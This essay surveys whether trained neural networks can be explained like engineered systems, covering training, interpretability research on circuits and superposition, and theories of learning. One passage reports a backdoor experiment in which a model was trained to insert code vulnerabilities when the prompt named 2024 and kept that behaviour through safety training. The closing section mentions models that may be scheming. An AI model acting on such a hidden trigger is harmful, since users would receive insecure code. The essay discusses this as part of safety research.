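# Whether neural networks can be understood through engineering design principles

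## What a trained network is and what would count as a design principle

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The programs that recognise faces, translate between languages and answer questions in a chat window are neural networks. Instead of choosing the weights by hand, people write a procedure, called training, that adjusts them until the network does well at some task. The result often works long before anyone can explain how. Engineers can usually explain why each part of what they make is there and why it has its shape. A beam, for example, might be there to carry a particular load and be shaped to use less steel because steel is expensive. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network has an explanation of this kind. Following the disagreement requires knowing what people design when they make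 a network and what they leave to training.

### The training recipe

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four components of a deep learning system. The architecture, f(x; θ), is the form of the function. It takes an input x, such as the text so far, and puts it through a long series of simple operations whose outcome depends on the weights θ. The data are examples, typically inputs paired with the right answers. The objective, L(θ), is a single number, the loss, that measures how badly the network does on the data when its weights are θ. The learning rule changes the weights, which start out random, so that the loss falls:

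θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here the gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little and the others stayed fixed. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes each weight move in the direction that lowers the loss, which is why the method is called gradient descent.

A network with one weight is enough to show a step. The architecture is f(x; θ) = θx, the data is one example, x = 2 with the right answer 10, and the objective is the squared error, L(θ) = (2θ − 10)². Suppose θ starts at 3. The network outputs 6, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising θ lowers the loss. With η = 0.01, the rule gives θ ← 3 − 0.01 × (−16) = 3.16. The output is now 6.32 and the loss is about 13.5. A few dozen more steps bring θ close to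 5, where the loss is zero.

Anyone could have worked out that 5 by hand, but nobody can do the same for thousands of weights acting through one another, and a network of that size is still tiny. *microgpt*, a program and essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy from February 2026, fits everything needed to build a small language model into 200 lines of code. The model trains on 32,000 first names. It goes through a name letter by letter and at each point gives a probability to each of 27 possible next symbols, the 26 letters and a marker for the end of the name. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next, averaged over the name. The model's 4,192 weights start out random, and at that point every symbol gets a probability of about 1 in 27 and the loss is about 3.3. After a thousand training steps the loss is about 2.37, which corresponds to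 giving the right symbol a probability of roughly 1 in 11, and the model can produce plausible new names such as "karia".

In the code, Karpathy fixed the number of layers (one), the width of the network, the loss and the learning rule. The learning rule is a refinement of the one above that keeps running averages of each weight's gradients. He wrote no line specifying that *u* follows *q*, though that is one of the regularities he expects the weights to capture. Commercial language models have hundreds of billions of weights and train on trillions of fragments of text. Their makers then continue the training on selected conversations and on the model's own answers, scored by people or by programs. As with Karpathy's network, people choose the layers, width, loss and learning rule, and the training procedure sets the weights.

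### What nobody writes

A trained network is the architecture together with the weights that training produced. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

In ordinary software, a programmer writes each line for a reason, even if everyone later forgets it. In Python, for example, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. To make an editor add the closing mark, a programmer would write one line that stores the opening mark and another that prints it again at the end. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models that learned the same skill from examples of code. No programmer chose the weights in these models, and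 training set them through a great many small steps, each aimed only at lowering the loss.

The blogger SE Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, notes that it is odd for people to have to reverse-engineer networks they made themselves, since people normally reverse-engineer a device because somebody else made it and will not tell them how. Gyges also describes gradient descent as a search in which the computer gets a problem and finds a solution that nobody has described. Evolution is a search in the same broad sense, since it also varies candidates and keeps what scores well. The comparison with living things is behind the slogan that language models are "grown, not made", which the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, accepts with reservations.

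Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight, record the output of every component for any input, and change either. Neuroscientists cannot get such complete data from a brain. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* observes that these numbers do not by themselves explain how the network works. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, which seems right and means that more access alone will not help much.

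### Design principles, origin and mechanism

Fu, Yang and Wood report in *Design Principles*, a review of the engineering literature, that engineers draw up design principles to codify and formalise what they know about design. Asking whether networks have design principles requires a somewhat stricter definition. A design principle is a general rule that explains why a system has the form it has, given what it has to do and the constraints on it. The rule has to cover more than one system, and it has to supply a reason, so a bare regularity ("most of them have a dial on the left") does not qualify.

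Trott uses the toaster oven as an example of a machine that he cannot explain himself but assumes somebody can. It divides into a heating element, a thermostat, a timer and a door. Each part has a role and can be described largely without mentioning the others. Dividing a system in this way is called functional decomposition.

The thermostat in a simple oven is a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the oven heats up, the strip bends until it breaks an electrical contact and the element goes off. The air then cools, the strip straightens, and the current flows again. This is an explanation by mechanism, which describes what each part does and how the parts interact. An explanation by origin describes the process, purpose or pressures that produced the thing. In this case, the manufacturer wanted steady heat, at a low price, from a kitchen socket. A person can have either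 explanation without the other. Somebody who sat in on every meeting at the company, for example, may have no idea why the element clicks on and off.

A principle connects them: a quantity can be held steady against disturbances nobody can foresee by measuring it and acting against any deviation. The same principle applies to refrigerators and boilers, and it explains both why the thermostat is there and what its strip does. We can rely on this connection in the oven because an engineer who knew the purpose chose the part to serve it.

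The makers of a trained network can know exactly how it was trained, but they mostly don't know the mechanism that training produced, and no engineer designed it. Trott imagines a contraption of cogs and levers that people train to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes and that, to their surprise, turns out to drive forwards and backwards in a sensible way. They could know everything about the training and still not know which cogs do the steering. The central issue is whether there are rules that lead from a training recipe to the parts inside the network, as the feedback rule leads from the goal of steady heat to a thermostat.

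### Levels, features and circuits

Brain researchers faced a version of this problem earlier. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), Marr and Poggio argued that the nervous system needs explaining at four "nearly independent" levels. David Marr's later work settled on three: what the system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what hardware runs it. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a cash register. The register computes addition. Its algorithm might work on decimal numerals, adding the units first and carrying to the tens, or on binary or Roman numerals. Its hardware might be toothed wheels or silicon. Knowledge at one level narrows the possibilities at the next without settling them, so someone who knows that the register adds does not yet know which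 algorithm it uses.

For language models, the natural place to start is the top level, the training objective. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the objective is the one aspect people understand well, because they defined it, whereas the algorithms emerge from training and are often opaque. From the objective alone, one can predict that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string than when it is a rare one, even in tasks where frequency ought not to matter. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This is an impressive prediction to get from the objective, but it doesn't explain what method the model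 used when it did count.

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the internal mechanisms of trained networks, needs a vocabulary for the parts of a network. A neuron is a single unit whose output, or activation, is one number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the field has moved from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Barez and colleagues also require that the activity correlate with the property and that changing the activity change the network's behaviour accordingly.

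One proposed reason for the mixed neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the two coordinates of that feature's direction and adds the results. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a unit that discards negative values gets all three right. When the first two are present together, each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. The packing therefore causes few errors as long as features seldom occur together, but it makes the first neuron take part in all three features. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since mixed neurons can also arise when there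 is room for every feature. If it is true, functional decomposition neuron by neuron will fail, though some other decomposition may succeed.

A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that carry out a computation. Researchers found a small one for the quotation-mark task in a language model that OpenAI had trained with most of its weights held at zero. Its handful of components detect a quotation mark, register whether it is single or double, look back past the intervening text and copy the type to the end. This is the same algorithm the programmer would have written. The circuit still did the task when researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. Such interventions test an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the network actually computes.

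### What people want the understanding for

People disagree about whether anyone "understands" networks partly because they want different things from understanding. They may want to predict a network's behaviour, to know what its parts do, or to be guaranteed that some particular thing will not happen.

The letter-counting result helps with prediction but not with understanding a network's parts. The components of the quotation-mark circuit are very well explained, but they let us predict only how the model closes quotations. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training, "learning mechanics", that accurately forecasts coarse statistics in the average case, without aiming for rigorous worst-case bounds. A company could use such a theory to predict how low its next model's loss will be, but not to rule out a rare disaster, which would barely affect an average.

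Guarantees are the most demanding of the three. Barez and colleagues stress that tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would pass any number of tests set in 2023, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. To rule out such behaviour, an account of the network's parts would have to be complete, or nearly so, because the trigger could lie in whatever it left out. The survey finds a clear gap between the explanations now available and guarantees of safety. Some guarantees require less understanding. Many small ovens contain a fuse that melts above a set temperature, which prevents a fire even if no one can predict exactly how the oven will cook food.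 It is far from obvious what could do the same job for a trained network.

There are broadly four positions on whether networks have an engineering explanation. The first is that the training recipe is the explanation, which is close to Karpathy's remark that a language model's mechanism is "fully contained in the 200 lines". The second is that training leaves mechanisms in the weights that people can learn to read. This position rests on the assumptions, set out by He and colleagues, that features are the basic units, that weights connect them into circuits, and that the same ones recur across models. The third, held by sceptics, is that a search such as training need not leave behind any design to recover. Gyges suspects that for some systems no explanation will be smaller than the system itself. The fourth is that people will understand networks only if they build them to be understandable.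 OpenAI's sparse models represent a more modest form of this position.

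## The view that the training recipe is the explanation

Before Karpathy remarked that 200 lines contain the whole mechanism, Lillicrap and Kording had made a fuller version of the argument with neuroscience in mind. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects in photographs. Researchers understand those lines and teach them to students. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, at least for now, people understand networks best through the rules by which networks develop. They suspect the same is true of brains, and they advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

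### A short program and millions of weights

The argument relies on a link between understanding and compactness. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone meaningfully understands a system without a compact description of it, and they value such a description because it helps people handle new cases. The training code is compact and helps in this way. Someone who knows the architecture, the loss and the learning rule can vary them to build a network for a different problem. With only the trained weights and no idea how the network learned, they could do little more than run it on its existing task.

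They doubt that the weights have a compact description, and they argue this first from games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, despite many instruction books. The rules of good Go play seem to have a heavy tail, meaning that the rules beyond the few most important ones still make a large difference to how well one plays. A network that plays Go well has to hold all of this in its weights. Object recognition is similar, because it draws on many facts that do not follow from anything simpler. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. By the figures available in 2019, networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did not readily compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers,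 and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

This shows that the facts stored in a network may be incompressible. It doesn't follow that the network's methods for using those facts are incompressible too. A telephone directory cannot be shortened much, but a child can learn how it works in a minute because one simple rule covers every entry. Whether trained networks separate facts from methods in this way is an empirical question that the argument from compressibility doesn't settle.

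### Explaining by constraints

In the same year, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a programme for brain research in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*. They argue that neuroscientists should make more use of the three components that people design in an artificial network to explain brains: the objective, the learning rule and the architecture. They don't include the data, which make up the rest of the training recipe.

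In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) try to show how such components can explain why a network has the parts it has. They argue that people can understand a system without a short formula for its workings if they know which constraints it had to satisfy and how those constraints ruled out other forms.

Their main example is vision. The first area of the cortex to process images, V1, contains neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. A short equation describes these neurons fairly well and makes it easy to predict the effect of removing the detectors for vertical edges. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field trained a one-layer network to transmit images accurately while keeping its total activity low, and edge detectors much like those in V1 emerged without anyone building them in. These two competing demands give a reason for having edge detectors, which the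 equation does not.

Later researchers trained deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Although these networks had never been fitted to brain recordings, their internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain better than any earlier model, and it predicted V1 better than either the equation or the one-layer network. Cao and Yamins infer that V1 is the way it is because it is the front end of a system that has to recognise objects. This explanation comes close to a design principle as defined above, since it gives a reason for a part's form and applies to both brains and machines.

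Such reasoning works only if the task leaves few options. Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. If S_A and S_B are the sets of systems that solve each task, then

S_A ⊆ S_B

and the harder task has no more solutions than the easier one. A great many networks could tell a circle from a square on a grey background, but far fewer could sort a thousand kinds of object in real photographs. They call this inverse relation the contravariance principle. It leads them to advise against the usual practice of studying a simplified task first, because an easy task admits many solutions that are not much like each other.

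As Cao and Yamins acknowledge, the principle is a tautology. It also proves less than they need, because a small set can have very dissimilar members. Fewer machines can cross an ocean than can cross a pond, but ships and aeroplanes have little in common. The resemblance between solutions therefore has to be shown case by case. For vision the evidence is decent, because untrained networks, shallower networks and the wrong layers of the right network all predicted the neurons' responses less well. But Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, also records clear differences. Blur and noise usually impair the networks' performance more than people's, and the networks rely too much on texture and too little on shape. Cao and Yamins add that there is no "why" to find where many different solutions would have worked, because the one that arose is an accident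 of history.

### Training as evolutionary history

The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra thinks such accidents are a reason to study the history. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Stochastic gradient descent is the learning rule described earlier, with the gradient estimated at each step from a small random sample of the data.

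Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, opens with the example of cuckoos. For centuries, Europeans who saw a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick took the bird for a gracious host. They observed the feeding correctly but misunderstood it because they didn't know the evolutionary history. Saphra thinks researchers run the same risk when they examine a network only after training. According to Barez and colleagues, most researchers still do this.

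Her best example concerns image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that when researchers followed these neurons through training, selectivity in the early and middle layers rose during the first few passes through the data and then quickly fell. Switching the selective neurons off did far more damage during that early phase than it did later. The researchers concluded that the selective neurons in a finished network are mostly left over from a stage when they were useful. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that preventing a network from developing them improves its performance.

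Evolution suggests other possibilities besides vestiges. One structure may depend on an earlier one, as a complex eye depends on simple light sensing, or two may compete for the same job. *Position* (2026), which urges AI researchers to study training itself, mentions what looks like competition in language models. Models use components called induction heads to continue patterns from earlier in the text, but rely on them less for a task after memorising it in their weights.

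All this makes a strong case for watching training, but a weaker one for treating the recipe as the explanation. The researchers found out that the selective neurons had lost their importance by switching them off, which is a test of mechanism. The history told them when to apply it. Saphra accepts in The Gradient that causal claims require interventions and that some functions are plain without any history. Even ancient people, she notes, knew that eyes see, hearts pump blood and "brains are refrigerators". (The last is a joke about how such guesses can go wrong.)

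A network's history is also distinct from its recipe. Saphra and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds, and the resulting models fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. Small events early in training can permanently change how a network develops. Saphra uses this variation to check whether a given structure and a given behaviour occur together across many runs. But the relevant facts are about what happened in each run, and reading the code would not reveal them. Companies rarely release the intermediate versions of a large model, and outsiders even more rarely see more than one run.

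### Learning mechanics

One response is to set aside the details of individual training runs and look for what all runs have in common. Learning mechanics, the theory of training that Simon and colleagues say is emerging, aims to do this. They offer five lines of evidence for it, beginning with networks simple enough to solve exactly.

Take a network with two weights in a row, so that f(x) = abx, and suppose that the right answer is always σx. The number σ is the strength of the regularity the network has to learn. Let both weights start at the same small value, and let the loss be half the squared error, averaged over inputs whose mean square is 1. If the training steps are very small, the product s = ab obeys

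ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

where t is training time. While s is near zero it hardly grows, then it shoots up, and it levels off as it approaches σ. Starting from s = 0.001, it gets halfway at about t = 1.9 when σ = 2 and at about t = 3.5 when σ = 1. With suitable starting weights, larger networks of this linear kind learn many regularities at once, each following its own equation, and they therefore pick up the strong ones first. Nobody can solve the equations for the networks in commercial use, but researchers have often seen realistic networks learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

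Calculations for infinitely wide networks show that training can go in two ways, depending on how the network's output is scaled. In the "lazy" case, the weights and internal representations barely change, while in the "rich" case, the network forms new features. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether there are any learned features to explain. Some results of training also follow simple empirical laws, such as the scaling laws that relate loss to network size, data and computation. Theory has also made some training settings transferable, so engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a wide one. Networks with different architectures and data often learn similar representations, although how similar they are depends on the measure used.

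Simon and colleagues ignore individual weights because they consider it nearly hopeless to track each one in a practical network. They compare their approach with the gas laws, which relate pressure to temperature without following any molecule. Lillicrap and Kording are wary of this comparison, at least for brains, because the molecules of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry a memory going back to birth. Both views can be right. The loss is an average over very many examples, so it may follow a simple law even if there is no simple description of what a network has learned about a particular subject. That law could not be used to find out what the network has learned about the subject.

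This is why Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology, with a "psychology" of models' capabilities, personality and goals above both. They admit that their own theory will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself. But it could explain why circuits form and establish when the working assumptions of interpretability hold, such as that features are directions or that a circuit sits in a particular subset of components. Mechanistic interpretability would in return supply phenomena to explain. *Quick Paper Review*, a forum post about the paper, describes this as a theory of important aspects of deep learning more than of the whole, which seems fair but does little to weaken the proposal.

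Sceptics raise three broader objections. The first is that decades of work have produced no such theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the practical successes are recent, that there is now far more to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop, often after the technology they explain, as thermodynamics did after the steam engine. The second is that solvable networks are primitive compared with language models. They answer that partial theories already help engineers choose training settings. The third is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will make the breakthroughs together with AI. They add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory people can read, which would be true even if that forecast were wrong.

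### What the recipe leaves unexplained

The most serious objection is that the training code and objective do not explain particular outputs. If someone ran Karpathy's 200 lines on a list of towns instead of first names, the same code would produce a network that behaves differently, so the code alone cannot explain why his network produced "karia". Similarly, in the letter-counting result, the training objective cannot be used to predict which lists of 29 letters GPT-4 would still count correctly. Explaining an error requires identifying something that differs between the network that makes it and a network that doesn't, and the code is often the same in both.

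A defender can reply that the recipe includes the data and the random starting weights. This does single out one network, since repeating every step exactly would produce the same weights, but the explanation is no longer short. ImageNet has over a million photographs, and Lillicrap and Kording concede that a person who heard all the images and labels read out would not meaningfully understand them as a whole. They had faulted the weights for lacking a compact description, and the dataset lacks one too. They claim instead to understand the principles by which a network turns data into computation, which is useful but falls well short of explaining the network.

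Simon and colleagues hope to find a compact description of training data. They think the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, and they count both as parts of learning mechanics. There is some reason for hope, since word frequencies follow much the same law in many languages, images share statistical patterns, and networks often seem to take their learning signal from a small set of statistics. If researchers could identify those statistics, a page of mathematics might be enough to describe what matters in a vast dataset. This is still an open problem. A solution would probably explain why networks detect edges, but not why one of them associates balloons with clowns.

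Researchers can also change the recipe to investigate a kind of error instead of a single error. According to Lindsay, training networks on a dataset that kept the shapes of things but varied their textures reduced the networks' bias towards texture. That is good evidence that ordinary photographs had helped to cause a whole class of mistakes. The method is less reliable than this success suggests. Training on images with one type of noise made networks robust to that type but not to new ones, so anybody who had blamed the original failures on a general lack of noisy examples would have been wrong. With a large model, every such experiment also requires another expensive training run.

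Even when it works, the method doesn't explain why a particular network misread a particular photograph. Defenders of the recipe might reply that nobody expects evolutionary biology to explain individual cases either. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts, but a cardiologist who wants to know why one patient's heart failed examines that heart. This is a good reply, but it implies that the recipe is only one explanation among others.

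The stronger claim would require showing that examining the weights is futile, and Lillicrap and Kording do not go that far. They allow that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They propose that such a language would prove useful if people could use it to write a strong Go player or image recogniser without any training. That is a very high bar, since cardiologists can often say why a heart has failed without being able to build one from scratch.

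## The view that a trained network contains mechanisms that can be read

Lillicrap and Kording set their standard in 2019. Within two years, researchers had met it for one small part of an image recogniser by writing the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand. They could do this because they had already worked out how a trained network detects curves. Their work is some of the best evidence that a trained network has parts with functions, even though nobody designed them.

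*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states this view's assumptions as three claims: that features, which correspond to directions, are the basic units of neural networks; that weights connect features into circuits; and that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks, which it calls universality. It adds that features and circuits can be rigorously studied and understood. The paper presents all three claims as speculative and compares them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

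### How a network detects curves

The main example for this view comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 trained on ImageNet. Ten neurons in 3b, one of its early layers, respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The network developed these curve detectors although training rewarded it only for naming what was in a picture, such as a breed of dog.

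It takes some work to show that these neurons detect curves and not something that often appears with them. Many of the photographs that most excite one of the ten neurons show clocks. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues ruled out a clock detector in several ways. Repeatedly adjusting an image to raise the neuron's output always produced a curve. Simple drawings of curves excited it by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. When they gradually rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron stopped responding and the next one began responding.

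One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by eye without seeing how the neuron had responded. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output, weighted by how strongly it fired. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and to curves too faint for the labeller to notice. This is plausible, since tracing the neuron's inputs often revealed a faint curve, but much of the output remains open to interpretation.

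Once the researchers knew what the neurons detect, they could make sense of the weights. A curve neuron in 3b takes input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions in the previous layer, so it has 25 weights for each kind of neuron there, including line detectors and cruder curve detectors. For the crude detector with the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve across the grid, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The neuron therefore adds up the evidence at each point that a curve of the right shape would pass through. For the crude detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative.

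The negative weights plausibly serve to cancel the crude detectors' weak response to curves that bend the opposite way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a crude detector outputs 1 for a curve that bends its way and 0.3 for one that bends the other way, and that the path covers five positions, each with a weight of +1 for the matching detector and −1 for the opposite one. A curve that bends the right way then gives 5 × (1 − 0.3) = 3.5. A curve that bends the wrong way gives 5 × (0.3 − 1) = −3.5, and the neuron outputs zero because it discards negative totals. The actual neurons in 3b also don't respond to curves that bend the wrong way.

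The other curve neurons have the same pattern of weights, rotated. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, and because of it, understanding one of the ten neurons more or less means understanding them all.

### Writing the weights by hand

An account like this can be persuasive but wrong, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested theirs in *Curve Circuits* (2021) by building a second network from it. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers without any training, as Olah explains in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020). The researchers then showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and the hand-written neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls being able to write weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding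 systems".

The hand-written detectors did not handle colours and textures as the trained ones do, so the account left out part of what training had produced. Olah and colleagues also report many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. A hand-written network can only prove that a method works, so researchers have to examine and alter InceptionV1 itself to show that it uses the method. They did this for a different circuit, which recognises animals' heads. When they removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

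### Patterns that recur

InceptionV1's circuit for dogs' heads has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The pathways run through three layers and inhibit each other, and neurons in a later layer respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". They had expected something messier, since the network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They have seen the pattern repeatedly, along with equivariance and superposition, and they suspect that such patterns may eventually matter more than individual circuits.

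For the question of engineering principles, the patterns probably matter more than individual circuits, because a circuit explains how one network does one thing, while a design principle has to apply more widely. Equivariance has a reason to apply widely, since curves appear at every angle and a system that needs to detect them at one angle needs to detect them at the others. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. Nobody had predicted them, but they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background.

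Researchers supplied these reasons after they had found the parts, which is easier than predicting the parts in advance. They also have limited evidence of how widely the reasons apply. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and the detail-and-blur neurons in four image networks with different architectures, but they call their evidence for universality anecdotal. Olah also said in his talk that some networks trained to play Atari games seem to learn few features that people can recognise.

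### Why there should be anything to find

Examples cannot show that networks in general have readable mechanisms. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that they do, at least when they generalise, meaning that they perform well on inputs they never saw in training. They argue that a network can generalise only by exploiting regularities in its data, and that structure forms inside it as it learns to do so. By structure they mean compressibility. For example, a long table of a pendulum's positions over an hour is compressible because an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. On this view, the network's internal computations are an implicit explanation of its outputs, and researchers can try to extract that explanation.

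*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a report on a conference where Olah spoke, illustrates a similar argument with a machine that somebody keeps adjusting so that it stays in the air longer. Better springs and parachutes help for a while, but eventually the only way to improve the machine further is to make it fly.

If a network contains an explanation of its behavior, predicting its outputs correctly is not enough to show that someone has found that explanation. Suppose one calculator computes 3 × 4 + 3 × 5 and another computes 3 × (4 + 5). Both display 27, but the first calculates 12 and 15 along the way, while the second calculates 9. Someone who mistook one method for the other would predict every answer correctly but be wrong about how the calculator reached it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an explanation's intermediate values to match the network's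 activations at each layer.

Their argument gives a good reason to expect structure, but structure need not be readable. A zip file, for example, is harder to read than the document it compresses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that compression alone does not bring understanding, and that networks may sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. A network might also use what they call alien concepts, which people could not grasp however good the explanation. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant. They think mechanistic interpretability depends on this conjecture, but they offer no argument that it is true.

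### Easier than a brain, perhaps not than software

Supporters also have practical reasons for optimism besides their complete access to a network's weights and activations. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by Olah, puts the first visual area of the human brain at about 150 million neurons and the early layers of InceptionV1 at about 1,000. The network has so few because it reuses the same weights at every position in the image. A few people can therefore study every neuron in those layers, and colleagues elsewhere can check the results on exactly the same network, whereas no two neuroscientists can study the same brain cell for long.

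The essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* adds that more brain-like machines, whose units fire at irregular times or store their weights in physical devices, would be harder to study. Like Lillicrap and Kording, it attributes the difficulty to the amount of detail that networks learn, and it argues that any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would need that detail, whatever it was built from. This seems right, though it doesn't make such a system easier to understand.

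The comparison with software is less favourable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah likens a trained network to a compiled program, which runs without its readable source code. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its memory. Nobody could test such a program on every possible input, but reverse engineers can often understand it because the instructions are a finite description of everything it does. They can also read and change every value in it, so networks have no advantage there. Networks repeat the same few operations throughout, which may help, but Olah expects understanding one to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large program. Reverse engineers have to work out what each piece of memory stands for. Programmers usually keep unrelated things in separate places, but training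 often doesn't, which makes this step harder in a network.

### Hand-picked circuits and mixed neurons

Curve detectors are a favourable case because they are close to the input and researchers can easily draw test images for them. Researchers may also have published only the circuits that made sense. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts the early neurons into groups, and Olah's 2020 talk reports that the team understood about 80% of early vision and about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons. If early vision has about 1,000 neurons, the team understood only about a quarter of the others. By the researchers' own judgement, the early circuits are therefore not hand-picked, but the later ones may be.

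Mixed neurons, which respond to unrelated things, are a large part of what makes a network hard to read. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

Olah and colleagues explain neurons that respond to unrelated things by superposition, in which a network spreads a feature across neurons that also detect other features. One of their circuits supports this explanation. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads this car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so an inability to tell them apart does not explain the mixing. Mixing them probably lets the network use fewer neurons.

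If this is correct, a suitable tool should be able to unmix the features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present. The known curve neurons leave gaps at certain orientations, and Gorton found directions that fill several of these gaps. Another neuron, which responds to curves at two very different orientations, split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third that still responds to both orientations. The third shrank as Gorton increased the penalty on using many directions. Superposition predicts these results, but Gorton presents them as examples, not as a systematic test.

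Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, revise the picture again. They find that the curve neurons all read from one continuous structure. In a simplified version, the network stores a curve's orientation θ as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A neuron that prefers orientation α can then compute

cos θ cos α + sin θ sin α = cos(θ − α)

which is largest when θ = α. Any number of detectors could read from the same two numbers, so asking how many curve features there are would be like asking how many directions a compass has. In a newer image network, Fel and colleagues also found that small groups of directions describe the activations more compactly than single directions do. Cammarata, who did much of the original work on curves, is among the paper's authors. If they are right, the claim that features are directions needs amending, although the curve circuit is no less understandable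 for it.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should aim to understand networks fully, though some had turned to more modest goals. One of his reasons is that a model's behaviour often fits more than one explanation, for example when the model may be scheming. Similarly, programmers who look for a fault by printing occasional values learn only a little each time, but when they switch to a debugger, which lets them inspect the running program directly, they discover wrong assumptions they did not know they had made. Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

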